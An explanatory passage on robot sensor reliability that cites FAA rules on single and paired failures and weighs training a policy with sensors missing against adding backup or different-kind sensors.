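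The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on airliner systems, requires that no single failure be catastrophic, "regardless of its probability", and that each catastrophic condition have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. Failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two sensors on one power supply would not count as two. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind this guidance, also limits the risk from pairs of failures when one could go unnoticed for more than one flight, as a backup sensor's failure could if nobody checks it.

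### When neither remedy replaces the other

Training can't recover any of the loss from a failure on the ledge, so the robot must either stay away from the ledge or have another source of the reading, such as a backup sensor.

A backup sensor adds little if training the policy can prevent most of the performance loss from a sensor failure. For the robot-arm model π0.5 after blackout training, a spare scene camera could raise success by only about 0.6 percentage points, even if the original always went black. A spare wrist camera could help much more, because the trained model still usually failed when that camera froze. However, the robot would need a way to detect the frozen image and switch to the spare.

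A designer can combine the remedies by first training the policy with sensors missing, then measuring its return without each sensor and each pair of sensors. The designer can then buy backups for the sensors whose loss, alone or in a pair, still does the most harm, and adjust the policy's precautions to the failure probabilities with those backups in place. Choosing the backups first could waste money on sensors that the trained policy doesn't need.

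Some causes of failure disable identical sensors together, so the backup needs to be a different kind of sensor. For example, low sun can blind two identical cameras, while a range sensor beside the camera may keep working. But a range sensor measures distances and doesn't produce the image the policy expects, so the policy has to learn to act on distances, including when the camera provides no information.
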